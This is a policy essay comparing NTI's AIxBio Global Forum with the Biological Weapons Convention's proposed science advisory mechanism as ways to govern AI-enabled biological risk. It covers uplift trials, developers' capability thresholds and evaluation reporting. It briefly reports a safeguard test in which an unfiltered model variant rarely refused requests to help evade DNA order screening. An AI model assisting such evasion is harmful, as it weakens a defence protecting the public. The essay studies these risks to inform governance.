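# AI and Biology: A New International Forum or Existing Bodies?

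## The gap between AI policy and biosecurity, and the argument for a new forum

Artificial intelligence is making it easier to engineer living things. AI systems help researchers design proteins, plan experiments and develop vaccines, and the same capabilities could help someone make a biological weapon. People in AI policy deal with how companies build, test and release models, while people in biosecurity try to prevent the theft and misuse of biological agents, data and skills. No international body is responsible for managing the risks that involve both fields.

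The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposed a new forum on AI and biology in October 2023. Since 2024 it has convened one, now called the AIxBio Global Forum. "AIxBio capabilities" are AI capabilities that help people understand, design or build biological systems. Others would rather build on what already exists: the World Health Organization, the international AI summits, or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty in force since 1975 that bans biological weapons. Which approach is better depends largely on what one thinks the risk is.

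### Two kinds of model and two worries

General-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, learn from broad data and can do many kinds of tasks. Biological AI models, also called biodesign tools, learn from biological data such as protein structures or genomes, and they predict or design biological parts. *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), the NTI report that proposed the forum, described quite different users for the two. A general-purpose model can explain published methods to people with little training, though it may also invent details that a beginner cannot spot. A biodesign tool mostly serves specialists, who then have to test its designs in the lab.

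People worry that general-purpose models will make it easier for novices to produce known pathogens, and that biological models will help skilled people design agents worse than anything in nature. This distinction was clearer in 2023, when Carter and colleagues thought that chatbots would produce new toxin or pathogen designs only if they incorporated biodesign tools. Anthropic and OpenAI now test their general-purpose models on biological design problems because they worry about what those models could help experts do.

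How much AI helps novices is disputed. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, working without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them had the ordinary internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

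The models may still be useful. Only nine participants across both groups finished, so the trial had little power to detect any but a very large effect on completion. The AI group had a higher success rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Those models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since.

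The developers' own findings from 2026 sound more alarming. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and deploy known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated its Claude Mythos 5 model as past the lower threshold but short of the higher. It found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and added that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that biology experts gave the model a median of 2 on a 0-to-4 scale of usefulness, and that none of its experts had yet scored a model level with a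 world-leading specialist. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in its system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). It treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help with known threats, but not as able to help experts create highly dangerous new ones.

OpenAI called its rating precautionary. Three of its four tests of novice help came out above the marks the company had set, but two of those may have become too easy to be informative, and further laboratory studies could change the conclusion. Anthropic likewise finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the lower threshold. So the ratings and the trial do not flatly contradict each other. Hong and colleagues counted finished laboratory work by beginners with older models, while the companies reason from test questions and expert opinion about newer ones, and choose the higher rating when unsure. At present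 the case that AI helps people who already have skills looks stronger than the case that it enables beginners to make weapons. Anthropic's testers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while users who did not know carried them forward. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, points out that physical obstacles also remain, since somebody with a protocol still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory.

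Each company sets its own thresholds and then decides whether it has crossed them, which should bother sceptics and worriers alike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Anthropic's November model had not reached the higher threshold, but asked what score would have counted as reaching it and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* (2026), an outside critique of the September decision, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to have independent risk assessments. Outside testing can find problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no step change in biological ability, but it did find that an early variant, with its outer filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused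 every such request. However, SecureBio could run these tests only because OpenAI gave it access.

### Four jobs for an international arrangement

An international arrangement might do any of four jobs here:

1. Assess the risk jointly, so that governments, companies and scientists share a picture of what the models can do, instead of relying on each developer's account of its own.
2. Agree methods for safeguards and for capability evaluations, which are tests of how well an AI system performs specified tasks, in this case tasks relevant to biological misuse. A rating in one company or country would then mean the same in another.
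3. Set binding duties. The White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026, covers biosecurity but is voluntary. As Panjabi observes, it largely leaves companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act on.
4. Include countries without advanced AI. An engineered epidemic would reach them too, and they have little influence over the models.

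*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the American think tank Carnegie Endowment, similarly divides the governance of AI as a whole into scientific understanding, norms and standards, shared access to the benefits, and collective security.

These jobs conflict. A joint assessment has to specify which agents, functions and data are dangerous, and that list would also help an attacker. The experts whom Carter and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how to handle this. Some wanted the sensitive work done inside intelligence or security agencies, some in a restricted circle of trusted developers, and one preferred a formal mechanism independent of governments. Yet a more open process would do the most to bring in developers from non-Western countries, whose practices the interviewees knew very little about. States are also needed to impose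 binding duties, while developing good testing methods requires the people who build the models. One body is unlikely to do all four jobs well.

### Three things that "a new forum" can mean

NTI proposed a convening body, which would bring people together and publish advice but could not bind anyone. Its members would be AI developers from industry and academia and biosecurity experts from government and civil society. They would meet regularly, share good practice on safeguards, watch for new risks and build common resources. Carter and colleagues also wanted this group to "establish global norms", which it could do only by persuasion.

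An intergovernmental body, by contrast, has states as its members and acts on powers they have given it. A few of the NTI interviewees wanted one for AI safety, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. Others thought AI changes too quickly and affects too many sectors for such central oversight.

People who call for a new forum may also mean a new treaty. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). In *“AI可能毁灭人类”喊到安理会上，若真发生会多恐怖？*, the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026) listed two further requests from the same speech: a system for states to verify each other's promises, and common global standards for testing AI risks, with a procedure for reporting incidents. The three requests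 need different institutions. A ban needs a treaty or something close to it, verification needs states willing to be inspected, and a convening body could draft testing standards as soon as next month.

An argument for one kind of forum may not support another, and may even count against it. If the problem is that treaties are slow, that is a reason to choose a convening body over a new treaty. But a convening body is the wrong remedy if the problem is that companies can walk away from voluntary promises.

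### NTI's argument and the objections to it

The recommendations are those of Carter and colleagues, not of the more than 30 experts they interviewed. NTI is also not neutral about the idea, since it went on to run the forum it had recommended. The argument still deserves an answer on its merits. It rests on four premises, some stated in the report and others assumed.

One argument for a new forum is that the risk crosses borders. Epidemics do, but the largest general-purpose models could still be regulated domestically, because only a few companies in a few countries can build them. The Carnegie Endowment expects much of the regulation of AI to be domestic. The argument for international rules is stronger for biological models, which get less public attention. Academic groups build many of them with modest computing power and release them openly, so a strict rule in one country would do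 little about a tool that anyone can download from another.

NTI also assumes that companies and scientists must take part alongside states, which is hard to deny. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single underlying model in two versions: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos, which is for organisations that apply and pass the company's own vetting. A private firm is already deciding who gets the more permissive version, and a meeting of diplomats without it would lack most of the facts. Including firms is a concern, though, because they have a commercial stake in how strict the safeguards are. Carter and colleagues conceded that developers might not share much about their methods, which can be proprietary, and some of their interviewees thought that government requirements could suit large developers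 better than small ones. Companies can also take part without being members, since a body of states can call them as witnesses.

Carter and colleagues were writing about national regulation when they argued that traditional oversight cannot match the rate of change, and that governments should streamline their rule-making or empower nimble non-governmental bodies. The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar argument about treaties, judging that negotiating and ratifying conventions "will be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term". That seems right about new treaties, but broad wording in an existing one can still apply as technology changes. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, summarise the Convention as a ban on biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful purpose, and such wording fits an agent that AI helped to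 design as well as one from nature. Details such as which tests to run and which safeguards to require do change too fast for diplomats, but quick advice on them helps little if nobody follows it.

The argument depends most on its last premise, that no existing body covers both fields. That premise is accurate as a description. Patrick and Barton find no integrated global framework for the risks of bioengineering, only overlapping treaties, organisations and networks. Carter and colleagues found that AI developers' work with biosecurity experts was ad hoc, with few chances to learn from one another. But a gap between two mandates does not by itself show that a new body is needed, because widening either mandate could close it. The Carnegie Endowment expects that some functions may need new institutions, but that existing ones will more often have to adapt. Patrick and Barton want both new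 frameworks and stronger old ones, and they put the Convention first.

Widening an existing body's mandate requires states to agree, which can take longer than starting a club, and the body may be poorly equipped for the extra work. In 2025 President Trump pledged to help enforce the Convention with an AI verification system. Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw an opportunity in the pledge, but described the treaty as under-resourced and in practice little more than a gentleman's agreement. The Convention also has no scientific body of its own yet.

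*Position: Without Global Governance*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, makes the more radical argument that widening the old frameworks will no longer work. Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders against lists of known pathogens, but AI can produce designs that are not on any list. The paper therefore proposes moving the main line of defence from biological products to the AI models, through an international registry that classes models by risk and controlled access to the most capable ones for vetted users. It also proposes a reserve to give countries fair access to help in health emergencies.

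*Position* and NTI both call for something new with many kinds of member, but they address different threats. *Position* is concerned above all with a sophisticated state adversary, and a statement of good practice will not deter a state with a weapons programme. Its tiers of access resemble export controls, which only governments can enforce, so its argument supports binding duties and gives a convening body such as NTI's forum at most a supporting role. Its claim that existing measures are largely obsolete also goes too far. Carter and colleagues described how DNA screening could be repaired by checking what a sequence would do as well as what it resembles. Many biodesign tools are already public, so a registry could not recall the copies in circulation.

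A remaining objection is that another body would add to the fragmentation. The Carnegie Endowment's paper supports both sides of this argument. It defends a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, because different tasks need different members and work can start before any treaty exists. It also warns that such arrangements create gaps and duplicated effort, and that dissatisfied governments go forum shopping, choosing whichever body suits them. The strength of the objection depends on the kind of forum proposed. A second treaty or a second intergovernmental body could create rival obligations for governments to choose between. A convening body issues no obligations, so governments would have less to shop for. The more likely problem is that the same small group of experts attends another set of meetings, while governments point to their attendance as a reason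 to put off harder commitments.

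## The AIxBio Global Forum: aims, members and outputs

On 11 January 2024, three months after its report proposed a convening body, NTI brought together specialists in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and international security to plan what it then called the International AI-Bio Forum (NTI 2024). The first meeting took place online on 10 and 11 April. According to NTI, more than 25 people attended, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US. In June a group of similar size met in Cambridge, England, and, NTI reported, discussed a research agenda and a paper on how the Forum should work. Two technical working groups started in the autumn, one on safeguards for biodesign tools and the other on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, counted more than 50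 experts across their two opening sessions.

### Objectives and structure

The project's official page, NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*, gives three objectives:

1. Develop a shared understanding of the biosecurity risks associated with AI.
2. Support the development and spread of tools and practices that guard against those risks while protecting beneficial uses.
3. Promote the adoption of national and global governance for AIxBio capabilities.

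Experts can make progress on the first two by meeting and writing. The third depends on governments and companies outside the Forum.

NTI convenes the Forum and publishes its work. The Forum has more than 25 members from companies, universities, nonprofits and policy institutes. Its working groups present their results to the full membership for discussion. NTI names only the 19 members who wanted to be named. They include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, the think tank RAND, Tianjin University and the Indian Institute of Science, as well as several Nigerian experts. NTI describes policymakers as part of the Forum, but it lists none of the 19 under a ministry or a regulator. The closest to a government policymaker is a member from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government.

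NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) explains this design and compares seven existing organisations. One of the two that NTI chose to imitate was the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent foundation that develops biosecurity tools. NTI noted that IBBIS might have limited reach without official ties to the UN. But working through the UN looked too slow, since its civil aviation agency takes about two years on average to produce a standard. NTI left open the long-term option of placing the Forum within the UN, but judged that states were unlikely to agree on a new UN body for AI. It also wanted the Forum to become an independent entity with its own staff within two to three years. NTI was still running the Forum in September 2026, and the three-year deadline falls in mid-2027.

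### The research agenda, the statement and the scans

The earliest output is a draft, NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (May 2024). It covers the stages of an AI model's development, from collecting training data to releasing the model, and then the step at which a DNA supplier would turn a design into a molecule. For each stage, NTI listed possible safeguards, open questions and the people already working on them. One possible safeguard is to leave pathogen data out of a biological AI model's training set. Nobody knew whether such a model could still reproduce the functions of a pathogen, or how much worse it would become at ordinary biology. Several companies and institutes were working on safeguards for general-purpose models, but NTI found "no coordinated effort" on training data, training methods or built-in refusals for biodesign tools. The agenda was meant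 to help the Forum and others choose priorities, and it contained no demands on governments.

The AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* came out in July 2025 and was intended for governments, among other readers. NTI announced more than 35 signatories, and the published list has since grown to 40. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, the geneticist George Church, the former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and an employee of Anthropic. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

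The signatories share the usual worries that AI could help novices and give experts new tools, and they think that pathogens worse than any in nature could be feasible within a few years. They also have two less familiar worries. AI agents that plan and run experiments might create unintended hazards, and AI designs might get past disease surveillance, medicines and the screening of DNA orders. If those defences weaken, biological weapons become more attractive to use.

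The statement's account of the danger is fairly specific, but its request is very general. The signatories want governments, companies, researchers, funders and civil society groups to cooperate on "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches" that would make the technology safer. They propose no particular law, test or deadline, so a government could endorse the statement without changing anything. In August 2025 NTI presented the statement in Geneva during a meeting of the working group on strengthening the Convention. The programme for NTI's *A Call to Action* (2025) shows that this was a 90-minute lunchtime event that NTI hosted alongside the meeting. The event gave diplomats a chance to hear about the statement, but it was not part of their negotiations.

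The horizon scans are more informative. Every six months, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, an author consults roughly 10 to 20 experts, reviews the literature and sends a draft to the Forum's working group for comment. The first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and drew on 21 experts. Teran reported that leading general-purpose models now beat human virologists on expert questions in their own specialities, and that researchers had used a genome model called Evo to generate 302 new versions of a virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which were viable. She also noted how fast restricted tools get copied. An open-source competitor to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, appeared within six months, with comparable abilities and a quarter of the training computation.

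The second scan shows the limits of publishing every six months. The experts interviewed for Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan: Spring 2026* expected steady improvement over the following 6 to 18 months. The interviews ended in early April. Later that month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Teran had to add a section on "step-changes" in the leading models. On one new test, Mythos Preview solved 30% of the bioinformatics problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve. The scans give officials a common starting point, but they will give little warning of sudden advances. They consist mostly of forecasts and open questions, and contain few requests.

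### Whether managed access came through the Forum

NTI's most specific proposal is managed access, which would limit the riskier biological AI models to vetted users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out four levels of risk. Anyone could download a model at the lowest level. The highest level would include, for example, a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory data. The developer would give the full model only to identified users with a specific project that needs it. Others with a good reason could use it through an online interface, which lets the host monitor for misuse without giving users the model itself.

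NTI has not been consistent about whether the managed access framework is the Forum's work. In a September 2026 essay for its 25th anniversary, NTI described the framework as part of its work through the Forum's working groups. One of those groups discussed managed access at its first session in 2024. But when NTI released the paper in January 2026, it presented the framework as its own and did not mention the Forum. Carter and Butchello relied on their own interviews and a workshop, and they state that they alone wrote the text. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) already included the idea of a written framework, and Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI, described managed access as an idea that NTI had championed.

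At least four of the Forum's named members contributed to the paper, so the Forum probably helped. But the paper still looks like an NTI project that Forum members discussed, so if developers adopt it, the Forum will deserve only part of the credit.

### The working group on evaluation

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched a third working group through the Forum, with technical advice from SecureBio. Its participants come from organisations in China, the European Union, the UK and the US that develop or run biological capability evaluations. Evaluators in these places have been developing their methods in parallel, often with little contact with each other. NTI said at the launch that the group aims to stop people from mistaking a difference between two tests for a difference between two models.

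NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the group's terms. Participation is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the membership. Participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. They may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. They must not share unpublished test questions, exact prompts, ways around a model's safeguards or laboratory protocols. The group has no power to test or certify a model, audit a company's safety framework or decide whether a company should release anything.

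Within those limits, it plans to compare published methods and examine whether they measure what they are supposed to and whether repeated tests give similar scores. It will also connect test results to public accounts of how an attack might happen. NTI expects four initial products: a research agenda, a taxonomy of evaluations, a shared reporting template, and an exercise in which participants decide how they would respond to the same finding. The exercise should show whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker, or how much risk to accept.

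The taxonomy could clear up a lot of confusion, because people use "evaluation" for studies that measure different things. Capability evaluations, such as the test questions that Anthropic and OpenAI use, are one kind. A safeguard evaluation measures whether protections hold, as when SecureBio checked whether a model refused to help people evade DNA screening. An uplift study, such as the trial by Hong and colleagues, measures how much better people perform with AI than without it. A model that does badly on a safeguard evaluation might still be too weak to help anyone, and a very capable model might refuse every request.

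### Two scores for one model

NTI illustrates the reporting problem with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. Changing it from "max" to "high" can affect the score, and evaluators do not always report which they used. Suppose a British and a Chinese evaluator put the same 100 questions about failed virology experiments to the same model. The British evaluator reports 61 correct answers and the Chinese evaluator 74. An official who sees only these (made-up) totals might suspect that the developer had changed the model between the tests, or that one of the evaluators was careless. Completed templates would show something like this:

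| Field | British evaluator | Chinese evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same | Same |
| Reasoning effort | High | Max |
| Tools available to the model | None | None |
| Questions and marking | Same 100 questions, same answer key | Same 100 questions, same answer key |
| Correct answers | 61 | 74 |

The setting now seems the most likely cause of the difference. The templates do not prove that it explains all 13 points, since a model's score can also vary between runs, but they give the British evaluator reason to repeat the test several times at max. If the score comes out near 74, that would settle the dispute and show that neither evaluator made a mistake.

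A template would help less if the evaluators had used different questions. Perhaps one set tested recall of published methods and the other tested diagnosis of failed experiments, though both were labelled "virology". Those scores would not be comparable even if the settings matched. NTI acknowledges that reporting cannot establish that two methods measure the same thing. Somebody would have to run both sets of questions on the same system, and the evaluators could not exchange unpublished questions through the working group.

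A template also could not settle which score should count. The result at max is the better guide to what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because a low score is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to draw the ability out. The result at high may be more relevant to a product that offers users nothing above it. Whether 74 is dangerous depends on who the attacker is and what obstacles they face.

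Governments that agreed on all of this could still act differently, because one might accept more risk than another. Several experts told Teran that the field had focused on producing evaluations without first deciding how much risk is tolerable, and that the results cannot guide policy until someone decides this. The working group plans to study how risk thresholds affect decisions, but it has no authority to set them.

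### Has anyone adopted its advice?

NTI's pages on the Forum name no government or company that has changed a rule or practice because of it. In the anniversary essay, NTI credits the working groups with scans, proposals and prototypes. One prototype tags a DNA sequence with a signed record of how it was generated or modified. NTI can show actual use for older projects, such as a tool for screening DNA orders that it helped create and IBBIS now distributes.

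Two developments that might be credited to the Forum are not evidence of its influence. Google DeepMind already offers AlphaFold 3 on different terms to different users, but Carter and Butchello cite this as a precedent for their framework, not a result of it. In February 2026 two American senators introduced a bill to make DNA suppliers screen their orders. Teran calls it an important policy development but does not claim that the Forum played any part in it.

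This is weak evidence of failure. Officials rarely credit a meeting for a decision, and private discussions leave little evidence. The Forum is also under three years old, and its most practical working group only began this summer. However, NTI itself wrote in 2024 that, to justify staying independent in the long run, the Forum would need to show that it can develop effective measures and that "key stakeholders are adopting these solutions". The Forum has not yet publicly shown that they are.

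### Criticisms and replies

There is little published criticism of the Forum, and some of the sharpest comes from NTI itself. NTI's most important criticism is that an independent body may have "limited ability to influence global norms", and nobody has to follow the Forum's advice. NTI counters that an independent body can act quickly. The Forum first met six months after NTI proposed it, when a UN agency might still have been negotiating its mandate. This speed is a real advantage for technical work, but it matters less for the Forum's statement, which took another fifteen months and contained no requests that required speed.

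NTI also recognised that whoever pays for the Forum might gain undue influence over it. It said the Forum's leaders should take steps to prevent this, but promised no particular safeguard. The charity Sentinel Bio paid for the managed access paper, and one of its employees, Claire Qureshi, is a member of the Forum, contributed to the paper and signed the 2025 statement. Nothing suggests that she or the charity distorted the work. These ties suggest that the Forum would find it awkward to reach conclusions its funders disliked, though this is an inference, not a critic's finding. Publishing the Forum's budget and donors would help.

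The claim that members are self-selected is also an inference, based on how people join. NTI invites participants who already work on these risks, so the Forum probably hears too little from scientists who think the danger is exaggerated or who want biological models to stay open. At least 13 of the 19 named members signed the statement. The argument for this approach is that technical work needs people who know the subject, and that the companies building the models take part. Their participation has led to little public commitment so far. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, the only named member from a leading developer of general-purpose models, is not on the published list of signatories.

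The statement is vague, but 40 people from many countries and professions probably could not have agreed on anything much more precise. NTI's later documents are more precise, but the scans have only one author and the managed access framework has two. The evaluation group will have the same difficulty reaching agreement if it tries to produce a template detailed enough to be useful.

The best argument for the Forum is that it gives American and Chinese specialists a way to talk. Official cooperation on biosecurity is difficult while the two governments treat each other as rivals, but Teran judges that unofficial talks between experts still work. She writes for NTI, which organises such talks, so her judgement is not independent evidence. An outside post on the website LessWrong, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, lists the new working group as a sign of growing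 attention to biological models, but argues that basic measurements of them are still missing.

At its launch, the group had a list of expected products but no results. Chinese and American evaluators may be able to meet only because the group bans non-public material, since the experts in Teran's first scan feared that export controls could extend to model evaluations. The ban also excludes unpublished tests from the discussion, including those that developers run on their own models before release.

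## The case for the Biological Weapons Convention

The Convention already bans the weapons that people fear AI will help someone make. Under Article I, states parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. That wording covers AI-designed agents without anyone having to add them to a list.

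The ban is also legally binding on 189 countries, according to Prior (2026) in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Article IV requires each country to prohibit and prevent the same conduct on its own territory, so the treaty reaches companies and individuals through national law, while the Forum can only make requests.

But because the ban depends on purpose, it doesn't cover most of what AI developers do. A company that releases a model for designing medicines has a peaceful purpose, even if a stranger could misuse the model. A digital design is also not itself a biological agent. A government that used AI to design a biological weapon would break the treaty's ban on developing one, but the treaty has no rule on which tests an AI developer must run or which users it must turn away. The Convention is therefore a much more natural place for a rule against AI-designed weapons than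 for rules about AI models.

### What the treaty lacks

According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres told states parties on 7 December that the Convention has no permanent body to assess science, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation and no way to verify compliance.

The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining the treaty, and because the treaty had no verification system, no inspector had the right to look for it. In the 1990s states parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Richard Guthrie recounts this history in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but still gives the Convention much of the credit for keeping biological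 weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody knows how many programmes governments would have started without the treaty.

The scientific gap is partly due to a lack of resources. The Convention's secretariat has four full-time staff, and one of those posts is funded only to 2027. The International Science Council (2025) called for a dedicated advisory body to assess relevant science systematically and continuously.

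Companies have no seat under the rules of procedure, which admit states, intergovernmental organisations, and nongovernmental organisations and research institutes (30 of the last group attended the annual BWC Meeting of States Parties in 2025). An employee of an AI company can speak at a side event, but the developers who know most about the models take no part in the negotiation.

States parties decide by consensus, so a single delegation can block a decision. Guthrie found that the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the current talks, while Iran and Russia had raised objections. But a rule that Russia, Iran, China and the United States had all accepted would be worth more than one that only friendly countries had signed.

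### The proposed science and technology mechanism

In 2022 the states parties set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. One of its tasks is to recommend a permanent source of scientific advice. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the design, and delegates have revised parts of it since. The mechanism would work like this:

1. The Review Conference, which meets every five years, chooses broad themes by consensus. The states parties' annual meeting could then assign specific topics within those themes, although delegations still disagree about that meeting's powers.
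2. A Review Group, to which every state party may nominate one expert, meets for four days a year and writes a general review of the topics.
3. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts takes up that review. In two three-day meetings a year, it writes a report with findings and recommendations. The Review Conference picks its members from the states' nominees.
4. If a question needs deeper study, a temporary working group of up to 15 people can examine it. Members may come from outside the mechanism, and the group's chair may invite experts from industry. The group can start only if it has funding and no state objects in writing.
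5. The Review Group reports to the states parties every year, and each Review Conference receives a compilation covering the previous five years.

Delegates did not agree on a reporting schedule until August 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, Russia and Iran wanted the Review Conference, held every five years, to consider the advice, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany wanted reports to go to the annual meeting. The British delegate argued that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice", and delegates reached a compromise a day later.

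The experts would serve in their own capacity, not as representatives of their governments. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has a scientific board whose 25 members serve on the same terms, which helps the board stay independent. The protection is imperfect because governments would still nominate the experts. The mechanism would also adopt its reports by consensus, but the draft requires reports to include minority views, so a dissenting expert could record an objection without blocking the report. Speakers at UNIDIR's August meeting thought recording dissent was often more useful than forcing agreement.

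### What the mechanism could do about AI

Scientists tested this design, using AI as the topic, while governments were still discussing it. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the exercise. The partnership, a network of scientific academies, held an online meeting in November 2023 to simulate the large open group. On 27 and 28 February 2024, it brought 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, to simulate the smaller committee. They heard three briefings and then discussed how AI might help or harm both security and international cooperation.

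The participants picked out AI-assisted protein design as the capability most immediately relevant to the Convention, since tools that design drugs quickly might also design toxins. They thought a temporary working group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists could usefully study it. They also suggested making AI a standing item on the mechanism's agenda and writing a primer for diplomats on what the tools can do and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical substance. They noted that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI.

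In the exercise, experts from very different countries agreed on a sober description of AI in two days. They did not attempt recommendations, so it is unclear whether they could have agreed on advice. The organisers also invited the participants, whereas governments would nominate the members of the real mechanism, and some of those governments accuse each other of breaking the treaty.

The Trieste participants said one limitation of protein design tools was that they did not scale to more complex systems such as viruses, but researchers soon made working viruses with the genome model Evo. The Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, who chairs the working group, opened its August 2026 session by citing reports of AI-designed viruses and warning of a gap between such capabilities and governments' collective ability to understand and govern them. "Closing that gap is precisely why our work here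 matters," he told delegates.

An annual report would catch that kind of change far sooner than a five-yearly review, but it would still be slow by the standards of AI. Suppose the mechanism is running by 2029 and a company releases a model with new biological abilities that April. Under the 2025 draft, the Review Group meets within 90 days of the states parties' annual meeting, usually held in December, so an April release would miss the Review Group's 2029 meeting. The group would discuss the model in early 2030, the Reporting Committee would report on it later that year, and the states parties would consider the result in December 2030, 20 months after the release. Members could arrange extra meetings online, and a temporary working group might move faster if no state objected and somebody paid for it.

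The mechanism also could not check a developer's account of its own model. It would have no power to test models, demand data from companies or set a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 draft, it would have no "decision-making authority or rights on matters of policy". Members of the Reporting Committee would be expected to come from universities, research institutes, biological companies and military organisations, and the draft does not list AI developers. The people who run capability evaluations would mostly attend as guests, if they attended at all.

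The mechanism would do better at including countries without advanced AI, since each could nominate an expert on the same terms as the United States or China. Attending costs money, though, and in August 33 experts from developing countries attended with help from a sponsorship programme funded by several governments and the European Union.

### Where the negotiation stands

By the end of the August session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, according to a secretariat calculation reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The talks may be further from success than this figure suggests, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional and no state has to stand by any of it if the report as a whole fails.

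Delegates have also gone back on informal deals. On the first day of the August session, the chair asked them to confirm text they had already accepted in private, and they balked at the first paragraph. The next day, Russia held back several paragraphs on the science and technology mechanism until other delegations accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the report. CBW Events (2026) reported that in February the Russian delegation had called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, a description the chair firmly rejected.

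The hardest disputes have little to do with AI. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to export biological equipment or materials to them, while exporting countries want to keep the final say over what might contribute to a weapon. Delegates agreed on some of the wording in August and left the rest open. The United States objected to letting donors other than states parties pay into a proposed cooperation fund. The Netherlands indicated that it would probably not contribute unless the European Union could. The chair deferred the questions of what role consensus should have in the new bodies and what the annual meeting may decide.

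These disputes matter for AI because the report is a package. Many developing countries care most about the cooperation mechanism, which delegates have been drafting alongside the science and technology mechanism so that the two mirror each other. States could therefore lose a source of advice on AI because of a disagreement about export licences.

The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. The states parties' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. Even if the session succeeds fully, it will produce only recommendations, which the Review Conference would have to adopt. The chair has asked delegates to find ways for that conference to put some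 decisions into effect at once, because those decisions could otherwise be delayed until the next Review Conference, in 2032.

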